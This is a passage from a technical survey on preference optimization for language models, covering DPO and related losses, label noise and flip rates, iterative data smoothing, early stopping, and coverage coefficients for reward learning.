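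These differences mattered little in Tang and colleagues' main experiment. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel a summarization dataset and then to judge the trained policies. Under all six losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, with similar peaks at similar distances from the reference. The losses differed mainly in the β they needed, which was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others.

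The losses perform similarly partly because every smooth loss approximates a squared loss near a margin of 0. The effective regularization there is β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This ratio is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss that DPO uses, so DPO needs a larger β for the same regularization. Labels from a single model only weakly test how a loss handles human mistakes, but the losses also performed about equally when Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, judge the summaries. Removing the infinite optimum may improve quality only slightly for a developer who tunes β and picks a good checkpoint.

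### Strong preferences are sensitive to small errors

Even when fitted reward gaps stay finite, they are hard to estimate if the preference probability is near 0 or 1. A reward gap is the log odds of a preference, r = log(p/(1 − p)), so its slope with respect to p is 1/(p(1 − p)). An error of one percentage point in p shifts the gap by about 0.04 when p is 50%, and the slope is about 25 times as steep when p is 99%. With a hundred labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.2 if the true preference is 50%, but about 1 if it is 99%.

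Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how such errors spread to comparisons that the dataset lacks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of i against j are the log odds of i against k plus those of k against j. Differentiating this gives

change in p_ij per unit change in p_ik = p_ij(1 − p_ij) / [p_ik(1 − p_ik)]

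The ratio is large when p_ik is near 0 or 1 while p_ij is not, which happens when two strong preferences nearly cancel. In the paper's example, i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j only 2% of the time, so i should beat j 67% of the time. A model that learns 98.01% for the first comparison instead of 99% predicts 50% for i against j. One that learns 99.99% predicts 99.5% (the paper prints 96%, but its formula gives the higher figure). The two models' predictions differ by about 2 percentage points on the training pair i and k, but by nearly 50 on the new pair i and j.

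The problem extends beyond the logistic function. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the sensitivity can be arbitrarily large in any model where the preference probability is a smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing function of the difference in scores. Rankings of three or more responses are less sensitive than pairs in their analysis, but cost more to collect.

Xu and Kankanhalli then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of examples, the second beat the third at a rate they varied from 0 to 100%, and the data never compared the first with the third. The model's preference between the first and third jumped from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some jumps fell outside the range the formula predicts, which they suspect was due to the model's existing biases and difficulties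 in optimization. The experiment therefore supports the general warning better than the exact formula.

### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues attribute the overfitting of reward models after one pass over the data to responses that the dataset rarely compares. In their three-response example, a thousand comparisons between the best response and the second give a good estimate of the difference in their rewards. The third response appears in only one comparison, so fitting that label drives its reward difference to plus or minus infinity. If the third response happens to win, a policy trained on the fitted rewards will choose it and earn a reward of 0 instead of 1.

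The example can be made into a theorem. For any dataset of n comparisons, with n above 500, there is a problem with three responses in which the fitted rewards have at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily large loss on new data. The 9% is the chance that the rare pair appears exactly once (at least 36%) times the chance that the worse response then wins (at least 26%). For a fixed pattern of comparisons, the fitted rewards do converge to the true ones as n grows. The theorem still holds because the pattern it uses changes with n. The rare pair becomes rarer as the dataset grows, much as a larger collection of text keeps adding new, rarely seen responses.

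The same example shows why stopping early helps. If all rewards start equal, then after one gradient step each response's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. The best response has about 731 wins and 269 losses against the second, a net score of 462. The third has a net score of 1 or −1. The best response is therefore far ahead, whichever response won the rare comparison. But one step leaves the rewards far from their true values, and the second response ranks well below the third, though they are equally good, because it lost so often to the best response.

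Iterative data smoothing tries to keep this caution while training for longer. Every recorded winner starts with a label of 1. After each pass, the algorithm updates the reward model as usual and then moves each label towards the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − w) · old label + w · σ(m)

where w is the weight on the prediction. With w at 0.7, if the model gives the recorded winner a 60% chance after the first pass, its label drops from 1 to 0.72. The best-fitting margin for that pair is now 0.94 instead of infinity.

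The outcome for each pair depends on whether its reward gap or its labels change faster. When a pair appears often, the gap moves quickly while the labels are still close to the recorded ones, so it approaches the value implied by the observed win rate. When a pair appears rarely, the gap stays near zero, which keeps the model's prediction near 50%. The labels then drift toward 50% too, and the algorithm in effect discards the comparison.

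This works only for a limited period of training. Zhu and colleagues prove that the algorithm has a single resting point, where every label is ½ and every response has the same reward, so running it for long enough erases everything it learned. Their guarantee covers the period when the frequent pairs have converged but their labels have barely moved. They also describe a variant whose resting points include the true rewards, but it did worse in preliminary experiments and overfitted.

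The results of a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses matched the theory's predictions. Ordinary maximum likelihood and a pessimistic version that subtracts a margin of uncertainty from each reward both overfitted, while the smoothed model's loss kept falling. The simulation used only one random seed.

To test this with language models, Zhu and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and had it label comparisons from HH-RLHF at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula. They trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while with smoothing, the test loss kept falling until it levelled off. They then trained a 125-million-parameter policy against each reward model. The true reward started to fall within a few thousand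 steps with ordinary reward models but kept rising with smoothed ones. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, the two kinds of reward model differed little in loss and accuracy, yet the smoothed ones still produced clearly better policies.

In these runs w was 0.7, so the labels changed a lot after one pass, whereas the theory relies on labels that change slowly. The researchers also found that returning to the best checkpoint on a validation set after every pass helped, so some of the benefit may come from choosing well when to stop. Because the simulated labels contained only random error, the experiment couldn't show whether smoothing helps against shared biases. A model that has learned such a bias would smooth its labels towards it.

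Reward model developers have continued to limit the number of passes over their data. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models were trained on the same data a second time. Cohere trained for a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, then on about 350,000 better ones. It used soft labels, including 0.5 for ties and 0.999 for its most trusted pairs. The 0.999 label caps the best-fitting margin at 6.9. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that one pass worked best for a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Gao and colleagues, however, saw no harm from four passes.

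### A comparison that found no overfitting

*The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) reports that DPO did not visibly overfit on an ordinary dataset, although this effect of hard labels would lead us to expect it. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, for two to three passes on 5,240 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. They used two versions of the dataset, one labeled by the users themselves and the other by GPT-4 Turbo. They evaluated the model at each quarter of the run on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10.

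With GPT-4 Turbo's labels and β at 0.1, the score rose from 6.81 at the first checkpoint to 6.99 at the last. With human labels, it stayed between 6.64 and 6.74, slightly below the starting model's 6.75. The abstract says that DPO showed no overfitting on either set of labels, but the results section says that it overfit on the human labels at β = 0.1 and that lowering β to 0.00625 fixed this. With the lower β, the final score was 7.18.

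The training loss had fallen to 0.018 on GPT-4 Turbo's labels and 0.031 on the human ones. A loss of 0.018 corresponds to a margin of 4, or 98% confidence in the recorded winner. If typical pairs had a true reward gap of 1, even a perfect model would have an average loss of 0.58 on fresh labels. Users of a public website surely disagree more than a loss of 0.031 implies, so the model had almost certainly memorized many of their choices. The margins grew much as the theory predicts, but the study did not find a resulting drop in MT-Bench scores.

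MT-Bench was poorly suited to detecting overfitting to a few wrong labels, because its scores barely distinguished training on correct labels from training on mostly reversed ones. When Devanathan and colleagues deliberately reversed half of GPT-4 Turbo's labels, which leaves no information about which response is better, the score was 7.08, higher than with clean labels. With 75% reversed, it was 6.98. Reversing labels does affect the score when the dataset is larger. On UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 prompts, reversing 75% of labels lowered the score from 7.23 to 5.93.

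The Chatbot Arena data also had no validation split, so the researchers could not check whether the loss on new comparisons was rising, the most direct sign of overfitting. The first checkpoint came after at least half a pass through the data. In the summarization experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, weakly regularized DPO peaked after about a quarter of a pass, and this experiment would have missed a peak that early. Devanathan and colleagues suggest that their methods may have lacked sensitivity, and that the dataset may have been too small and the training too short.

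IPO's finite target evidently doesn't protect a model from badly chosen settings. In the study, IPO with a β of 0.1 scored 5.13 on GPT-4 Turbo's labels and 5.48 on human ones, well below the starting model. Tuning β on the human labels raised the score to 7.11, close to tuned DPO.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) found harm from unreliable comparisons. According to the paper, strong regularization keeps DPO from making the large changes that a poorly trained starting model needs, while weak regularization leads to overoptimization. The paper instead uses the comparisons to decide which of the original example answers to replace with the model's own, then retrains from scratch by imitation. This outperformed DPO both with simulated raters and with people working under time pressure.

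## How performance falls as the share of wrong labels rises

Flipped pairs have the most influence late in training, so the harm from a given flip rate should depend on when training stops. Classical theory mostly covers models trained until their loss is close to its minimum. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyzes what happens when training stops much earlier, as it usually does in practice.

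### Two clusters of prompts

Im and Li represent each prompt by its embedding, the vector of d numbers that a language model computes from the prompt just before predicting the next token. They assume that all embeddings have the same length and form two clusters of equal size. The correct answer is a single token, for example "yes" in one cluster and "no" in the other. Each of the n labels is wrong with probability ε. Training adjusts only the model's last layer, which turns embeddings into token probabilities. The risk is the share of new prompts on which the correct answer does not get a positive margin.

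All margins start at zero, so every pair exerts the same force. The first update therefore moves the last layer along the difference between the average embedding labelled "yes" and the average embedding labelled "no". The expected value of this difference is

(1 − 2ε) × (centre of the "yes" cluster − centre of the "no" cluster)

because each flipped pair cancels a correct one. With 20% of labels flipped, the difference has 60% of its full length, and with 40% flipped it has 20%. But it still points the same way, and only its direction decides which answer ranks higher. With unlimited data, any flip rate below 50% would leave the ranking unharmed.

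With finite data, sampling error in the estimated direction shrinks like 1/√n. Random label flips weaken the signal but do not reduce this error. To keep the same signal-to-error ratio at a flip rate of ε, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. Most of this increase therefore comes as the flip rate nears one half.

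Tight, widely separated clusters also protect the model, because the boundary between "yes" and "no" can tilt a long way before it crosses many prompts. If the clusters are diffuse or close together, even a small tilt puts many of the prompts near the boundary on the wrong side.

### The bound and its conditions

This reasoning holds only while the boundary stays close to its initial direction. The theorem guarantees that by limiting the training time t, measured as learning rate times number of steps, to

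t ≤ sin δ / (4β²D)

where δ is a small angle that limits how far the boundary may turn, and D is the largest curvature of the loss (¼ for DPO). The flip rate must also satisfy

ε ≤ ½ − A · [(2 + γ)/γ] · √(log n / n)

where γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated, and A depends on δ, γ and the angle between the clusters. The last factor is 0.03 with ten thousand comparisons and 0.004 with a million, so the permitted flip rate approaches 50% as the dataset grows. When both conditions hold, the risk is very likely to be at most

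c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

for some constant c. The flip rate does not appear in this bound, so within the permitted range the guarantee is as good with noise as without it. Concentration matters a great deal. With 512 dimensions, the exponential is 0.00004 at γ = ½ and 0.06 at γ = ¼. At γ = ⅛ it is 0.47, which guarantees almost nothing.

The shape of the curve near a 50% flip rate follows from symmetry. Reversing every label in a dataset produces a model with the opposite rankings, so the expected risks at flip rates ε and 1 − ε add up to 1. The risk at a 50% flip rate is therefore 50%, and the curve has zero curvature there, so it is nearly straight close to that point. Together, the two results describe a risk that stays near zero, turns upward, and then rises in an almost straight line to 50%. Im and Li also show that nearly the same results hold when labels come from a Bradley–Terry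 process.

The thresholds are useless in practice. The formal conditions require the two cluster centres to be at least 157° apart, and they allow an angle that wide only if the dataset contains more than 26 billion comparisons. That is over 600 times the 40 million pairs that Skywork-Reward-V2 started from. The conditions also require δ to be below 0.01, so DPO training must stop before any margin exceeds about 0.01. By then the loss would have fallen only from 0.693 to 0.688.

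Real embeddings partly match the assumptions. Im and Li measured them in Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements that express a particular attitude. The embeddings' lengths varied by less than 1%, and each embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as the centre of its cluster. But the centres were close together, 18 units apart for the better separated of two attitudes, while the embeddings were about 140 units long. If both figures use the same scale, the angle between the centres was about 8°.

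The theorem also leaves out that real answers run to hundreds of tokens, that training usually changes every layer, and that a policy can rank two given answers correctly and still write a bad one of its own. It is therefore a guide to the shape of the curve but is little help in predicting where the curve bends.

### The curves that Im and Li measured

To check the shape of the decline in accuracy, Im and Li first simulated embeddings with 512 dimensions and trained a linear model on them with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in small steps and averaged 100 runs at each rate. With concentrated clusters, accuracy barely fell until the flip rate was high. With diffuse clusters or fewer samples, accuracy began to fall at a lower flip rate, and the decline was closer to a straight line.

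They then trained all layers of Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over Anthropic's persona datasets, in which the model says whether it agrees with a statement. One dataset tests for a desire to remove safety precautions, and its two clusters lie close together. The other tests for willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents that cannot communicate), and its clusters lie further apart. Accuracy on held-out statements followed the predicted pattern under all three losses. On the well-separated dataset, accuracy stayed high up to a higher flip rate and then fell more steeply. On the other, it soon began to fall almost linearly.

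The agreement between the losses makes sense early in training because the first update has the same direction for each loss. But training every layer for two passes over the data goes well beyond the theorem's limits, so the predicted shape seems to hold more widely than has been proved.

Im and Li repeated the test with other models because the two datasets may differ in more than separation. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated the clusters most widely on both datasets and was least affected by flipped labels, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated them least and was most affected. This supports their explanation, though a more capable model might also resist noise for other reasons. They suggest that developers measure separation before training and use a noise-robust method if separation is low.

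### Slow decline, then steep

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) provides the most systematic early measurements for generated text. Its experiments used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering users helpfully, with a 770-million-parameter T5 model as the policy. For each prompt, Gao et al. sampled eight responses from the policy and grouped them into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs and later judged whether the trained policy's responses beat those of the starting model, so labels with no added noise were exactly right by the test's standard.

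They corrupted the labels in three ways:

- **Random noise** reversed each label with the same probability.
- **Stochastic noise** drew labels from a Bradley–Terry formula with an adjustable temperature, so that close pairs went wrong more often.
- **Gaussian noise** added a random error to each response's reward and then compared the results, much as an imperfect reward model would.

For each kind of noise, the researchers adjusted the amount to produce error rates from 5% to 50%, trained with DPO, and repeated the experiment with five to ten random seeds.

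Below an error rate of 30%, raising the share of wrong labels by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained policy still beat its starting point more often than not. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it lost to its starting point more often than it won.

This curve, measured on generated text, has the shape that the two-cluster model predicts. The benefit that remains when 45% of labels are wrong also fits the arithmetic above. At that rate, a dataset is as useful as a clean one a hundredth of its size, which may still be enough to teach the policy something when there are four pairs for each of tens of thousands of prompts. The flat part of the curve should not reassure developers much, because Gao, Alon and Metzler put the share of wrong labels in real preference data at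 20% to 40%, where the decline begins to steepen.

At the same rate, the three kinds of noise did about equal harm, so they conclude that the rate matters more than the type. But all three are unbiased, meaning that enough labels for a pair would reveal the better response. In a more recent experiment in *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped labels according to the length of the responses, so that the data seemed to favour short ones. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped this way, Dr. DPO, a variant designed to resist noise, did worse than ordinary DPO. Methods that cope with random errors can therefore fail when the errors are systematic.

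Stronger regularization did not help in Gao, Alon and Metzler's tests. Raising β did not offset the noise and sometimes lowered the win rate. Raising dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly hurt performance. Regularization that applies equally to all labels also limits what the policy can learn from the correct ones.

Discarding the close pairs worked better against stochastic and Gaussian noise, which mostly affect those pairs. Keeping only pairs with at least 80% confidence in the winner removed more than half of the data and still improved the policy at every noise rate, but a threshold of 99% removed too much. The filter did not help against random flips, because clear pairs were as likely to be mislabeled as close ones. The confidence scores came from the same reward model that determined the correct labels, so a developer with a less accurate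 filter should expect smaller gains.

### Large losses at a flip rate of 10%

Liang and colleagues, who developed a noise-tolerant method called ROPO, reported that DPO's performance drops greatly with only 10% of labels flipped. On TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate fell from 73.2% without added flips to 58.6% with 10% of labels flipped. It was nearly the same, 58.9%, with 20% flipped, then fell to 50.7% with 30% and 46.7% with 40%.

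The large drop at 10% flipped labels appeared on only one of the two datasets. In the same experiment on HH-RLHF, DPO's win rate was 58.3% without added flips, 62.5% with 10% and 59.2% with 40%. Random flips can't make labels more informative, so the rise at 10% must come from chance or some other feature of the training.

Part of the disagreement with Gao, Alon and Metzler comes from what "10%" measures. Liang and colleagues added flips to human labels that already contained errors. Some of the new flips correct old mistakes, so the total error rate is less than the sum of the two rates. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, adding 10% flips would bring the total to 30%, and adding 40% would bring it to 45%. The experiment would then cover only the right-hand part of the earlier curve.

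This can't be the whole explanation. Raising the share of wrong labels from 25% to 30% lowered performance by at most about 5 points in Gao, Alon and Metzler's study, while DPO lost almost 15 on TL;DR. The studies also differ in their judges and in the responses they compare. Gao, Alon and Metzler trained on pairs of responses generated by the model the policy started from, and judged the result with the model that had supplied the labels. Liang and colleagues used existing datasets, whose labels may reflect a different standard of quality from the judge's.

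A later version of the ROPO paper tested DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models and three datasets. The table shows the win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4. They are measured against the summaries that human raters had preferred for TL;DR, and against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, for the other two datasets.

| Policy and training data | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
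| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 |

Performance again fell most on TL;DR. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarization is more sensitive to noise because it is a more objective task than dialogue. The source of the labels may also matter. GPT-4 supplied the scores behind UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, so those labels start out nearly free of errors by GPT-4's standard. People supplied the TL;DR labels, which start out closer to the noise level at which performance falls steeply. Neither explanation accounts for why performance did not decline in the earlier test on HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset with human labels.

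The table doesn't show the accelerating decline that Gao, Alon and Metzler found. On average, flipping the first 20% of labels lowered the win rate by 6 points, and flipping the next 20% lowered it by another 4. Win rates against a fixed opponent may partly obscure the shape of the decline, because a policy that learns nothing from its labels still wins as often as its starting model, which may be quite often. The measurements are also rough. With 500 TL;DR test prompts, chance can shift the difference between two win rates by about 6 points.

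Two choices may have exaggerated the harm from the flips. Liang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and β on data without added flips and kept those settings for the noisy runs, though a developer who knew the data was noisy could have tuned for it. They also took the 90.6% score from a published model rather than a run of their own, so part of the drop in that row may reflect other differences in training.

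IPO was not consistently more robust than DPO. As the share of flipped labels rose to 40%, IPO's win rate on TL;DR fell from 62.0% to 45.2% for Mistral-7B, a larger drop than DPO's, but only from 54.2% to 51.6% for Llama-2-7B. The conference version of *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds four more realistic kinds of noise. ROPO beat the standard methods under all of them, and its lead grew with the noise rate.

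### A measurement from 2026

Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback and trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the result. One of the standard methods they tested, SimPO, resembles DPO but scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference policy. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of a fixed opponent, SimPO's win rate fell from 34.8% with the original labels to 24.6% with the flipped ones. After correcting for answer length, it fell from 32.1% to 25.1%.

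The starting model scored 14.7% and 17.1% on the two measures, so the flips erased about half of the gain from preference training. Cho and colleagues report only one result for SimPO with flipped labels, but when they repeated the training on the original labels with three other random seeds, the corrected score varied by only about 1.4 points. The choice of seed is therefore unlikely to explain a drop of 7 points.

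SimPO's two drops are much larger in percentage points than DPO's in the ROPO paper, where the same share of flips on the same dataset lowered the win rate from 90.6% to 86.2%. But the damage is about the same size when converted to log odds, as in the Bradley–Terry model. DPO's drop is then 0.43, and SimPO's are 0.49 and 0.34. The number of points lost depends as much on the opponent as on the noise, because a win rate of 90% leaves little room for differences to show.

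### Are correct pairs learned before wrong ones?

The two-cluster model gives a reason to expect this. Correct labels on similar prompts push the model being trained in a common direction, so their effects add up, while the effects of randomly flipped labels mostly cancel out. To fit a flipped label, the model has to treat that pair as an exception, which takes longer.

Suppose raters would always agree on the better response, but some of the labels are flipped. Learning what the pairs have in common lowers the training loss only until the pulls of the correct and flipped labels balance. At that point, the average loss is 0.33 with a flip rate of 10%, 0.50 with 20% and 0.67 with 40%. To get clearly below these values, a model must memorize which pairs have wrong labels. Real preferences also include close calls, which raise the loss at which memorization must begin. With noisier data, training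 reaches that point sooner, after a smaller drop in loss.

Experiments with language models offer some support. In the first version of the ROPO paper, a model trained for one pass still disagreed with flipped labels more than with clean ones. The later version compared the DPO losses of flipped and clean pairs on TL;DR. It used the model from the previous pass as the reference policy, so each comparison captured only what that pass had changed. The two groups had similar losses, and the gap narrowed from the first pass to the second, so in the second pass the policy was moving towards the wrong labels almost as much as towards the right ones.

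That is consistent with the model learning the shared pattern first and the exceptions later, but the difference was small even in the first pass. A more direct test would measure accuracy on both groups at many points within a single pass.

### What early stopping gains

Stopping early made a visible difference on TL;DR. With 20% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B won 56.8% of comparisons after one pass of DPO and 48.6% after three. This 8-point drop is slightly larger than the 6-point gap between its scores with and without flips in the table. Llama-2-7B fell from 42.4% to 39.2%, a change small enough to be chance. Without added flips, Llama-2-7B improved from 49.0% after one pass to 53.6% after two, and eventually reached 56.8%.

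Llama-2-7B's results also show that wrong labels do harm in two ways. After one pass, the run on flipped labels was already 6.6 points behind the run on the original labels, and no choice of stopping time would have recovered that loss. The gap in the table is 14.4 points because the run on the original labels kept improving with further training while the run on flipped labels did not. This missed improvement accounts for over half of the gap.

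Early stopping also guards against overoptimization, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw within a single pass through the data, without flipping any labels. A developer can stop at the peak without knowing whether wrong labels or overoptimization caused the decline that follows it.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is the obvious measure for finding the peak, but those comparisons contain wrong labels too. Random flips pull measured accuracy towards one half, as they do preference probabilities. At a flip rate of 20%, two checkpoints with true accuracies of 70% and 80% would score 62% and 68%. Their order stays the same, but detecting the smaller difference takes a validation set almost three times as large. If raters share a bias, the order can also be wrong, because the checkpoint that has learned the most bias gets the best score. Even correct labels would not make held-out comparisons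 a reliable guide, since validation loss predicted chat quality poorly in the experiments of Mahadik and colleagues. A safer way to decide when to stop is to have trusted judges compare the checkpoints' answers to a small set of carefully checked prompts.

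## Coverage: how well the data represent what the model will say

A learned reward that is accurate on its training data can still be wrong about a trained policy's responses if they differ from the ones raters compared. A coverage coefficient measures how far a policy has moved towards responses that are rare in the dataset.

Most analyses assume that the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset. Huang and colleagues define the coefficient for a policy π as

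C = average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π

C is 1 if training has not changed the policy, and it rises as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference policy. A low C therefore means good coverage.

Suppose the reference policy gives one of two responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, and the new policy gives each of them half the time. The ratios are about 0.5 and 500, so

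C ≈ 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 500 ≈ 250

K ≈ 0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 500 ≈ 2.8

The KL divergence is modest because it takes the logarithm of each ratio before averaging. Choosing the best of 42 samples also gives a KL divergence of about 2.8 nats, but C is then only about 21, since no response becomes more than 42 times as likely. A KL penalty is therefore about the same for both policies, although the first gives far more probability to a response that raters hardly ever saw.

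C is at least e^K, where K is the KL divergence, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. But K gives no useful upper bound on C. If a policy moves 1% of its probability to a response that the reference policy gives once in a billion times, K is only 0.15, but C is about 100,000.

### From error on the data to error under the policy

Let Δ(y) be the error of the learned reward on response y. A good fit keeps the average of Δ² small over the reference policy's responses, but a developer needs the error to be small over the new policy's responses. To connect the two, write the second average as a sum of products:

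average of |Δ| under π = Σ [π(y)/√π_ref(y)] · [√π_ref(y) · |Δ(y)|]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the square root of the first factors' summed squares times the square root of the second factors' summed squares. The first factors' squares add up to Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y), which is C. The second factors' squares add up to the average of Δ² under the reference policy. Hence

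average of |Δ| under π ≤ √C × √(average of Δ² under π_ref)

Statisticians call this step a change of measure. With C at 250, the error can grow by a factor of 16. In the two-response example, suppose the reward model is exactly right about the common response and overrates the rare one by 2. Its root-mean-square error on the data is 0.06, and its average error under the new policy is 1, almost exactly the most the bound allows. If the model were instead off by 0.06 on both responses, its error under the new policy would still be 0.06, and the bound would overstate it by a factor of 16.

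Error on the data shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a policy with a C of 250 may need 250 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Flipped labels increase that number further. In the two-cluster model, flipping 20% of labels multiplied the comparisons needed by 2.8. If the two factors multiply, the policy would need about 700 times as many.

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so strictly the argument applies to errors in reward differences, but its steps are the same.

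### Why a greedy learner needs every policy covered

A greedy learner adopts whichever policy has the highest learned reward. Compare its choice with some target policy that it could have adopted, such as the best one. The greedy choice scores at least as high as the target under the learned reward, so the true reward it gives up is at most

(how much the learned reward underrates the target) + (how much it overrates the greedy choice)

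The first term involves one fixed policy, so it is small if the data cover that policy. The second is harder to control, since the learner may have picked its policy because the learned reward was too high for it. Nobody knows beforehand which policy that will be, so a guarantee requires all-policy coverage, which means a low C for every policy the learner might choose.

A pessimistic learner scores each policy with an estimate that is very probably too low, so it almost never overestimates the policy it picks, and the second term drops out. The remaining term depends only on how well the data cover the target, which is called single-policy coverage.

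Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Two options have average rewards of 1 and 0, and every observation carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset contains N − 1 observations of the better option and one of the worse. A greedy learner picks the worse option whenever that option's single observation exceeds the better option's observed average. The expected loss is at least 0.075 for any N and approaches 0.16 as N grows. The data cover the better option almost perfectly, with C just above 1. But C for the worse option is N, so a bound proportional to √(C/N) does not shrink as N grows.

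The pessimistic alternative subtracts a penalty from each option's average:

penalty = √(2 log(4A/δ) / N_a)

Here A is the number of options, N_a is how often option a appears, and δ is the chance of failure the developer accepts. With 1,001 observations and δ at 5%, the penalty is 0.1 for the better option and 3.2 for the worse one. The worse option would now be chosen only if it had an observation above 4, which happens roughly once in 50,000 tries. In general, the loss is at most 4√(C log(4A/δ)/N) once N is large enough, where C is the value for the best option alone. This guarantee holds without giving the learner C as an input.

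*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) had proved a bound of this kind and shown that no method can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor when C is 2 or more. When C is below 2, the best option makes up over half of the data, and copying the most common choice works far better. For example, if the best option makes up 80% of the data and rewards lie between 0 and 1, copying has an expected loss of about 0.00001 after 50 observations. But copying fails completely once C exceeds 2, and no single setting of the penalty is optimal in both cases. A developer whose data consist mostly of excellent answers may therefore gain more from imitation than from optimizing a learned reward.

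### Coefficients that allow for generalization

The strictest coefficient is the maximum ratio, the largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses. It is never smaller than the average ratio, and in the two-response example the maximum is 500 and the average is 250. The maximum can be much larger than the average because it ignores how often the new policy gives the response. If the new policy gives some response once in a million times and the reference policy gives it once in a trillion, the maximum ratio is at least a million, but that response adds only 1 to the average ratio.

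Both ratios treat every response as unrelated to every other. A reward model can do better if responses share features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, a year before their work on iterative data smoothing, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the numbers in a language model's last hidden layer. Let φ be a response's feature vector, v a baseline vector, and Σ the average of (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ over the compared pairs. Their coefficient is

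‖Σ^(−1/2) (average φ under the target policy − v)‖

This coefficient takes the place of √C. Suppose the reward depends only on how many factual errors an answer contains, and the two answers in a pair typically differ by one error. If the target policy makes two fewer errors than the baseline, the coefficient is 2, equivalent to a C of 4. This holds even if the reference policy would almost never write the target policy's answers. If the two answers in every pair had the same number of errors, the coefficient would be infinite.

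The baseline is needed because comparisons only give information about differences between responses. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them can't show the weight on the first feature, which is the same for both, so without a baseline the coefficient grows without limit. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the coefficient is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

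Under these assumptions, maximum likelihood recovers the reward as n grows, in that the error on differences like those in the data shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The greedy policy can still be bad, and in a problem with four responses it loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every n above 1. The pessimistic version rates each policy by its worst case over all sets of weights that fit the data about as well as the best one, then picks the policy with the best rating. Its loss in the same problem shrinks like 1/√n. In general the loss is at most proportional to √(d/n) times the coefficient, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

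The constant is large because strong preferences are hard to measure precisely. It grows roughly exponentially with the largest reward gap the model allows, so allowing gaps of up to 5 instead of 3 makes the guarantee about seven times weaker.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the pessimistic approach to any class of reward functions, including neural networks. They ask which reward function in the class would be hardest to rule out, and define the coefficient as the largest value of

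(average error in the reward difference between the target's responses and baseline responses) / (root-mean-square error in reward differences on the data)

over all functions in the class. With the data's own responses as the baseline, this coefficient never exceeds the square root of the maximum ratio. It can come close to that size if the class contains every possible function. For weighted sums of features it is no larger than Zhu and colleagues' coefficient. If the target is the baseline itself, the coefficient is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good on average as the responses in the dataset.

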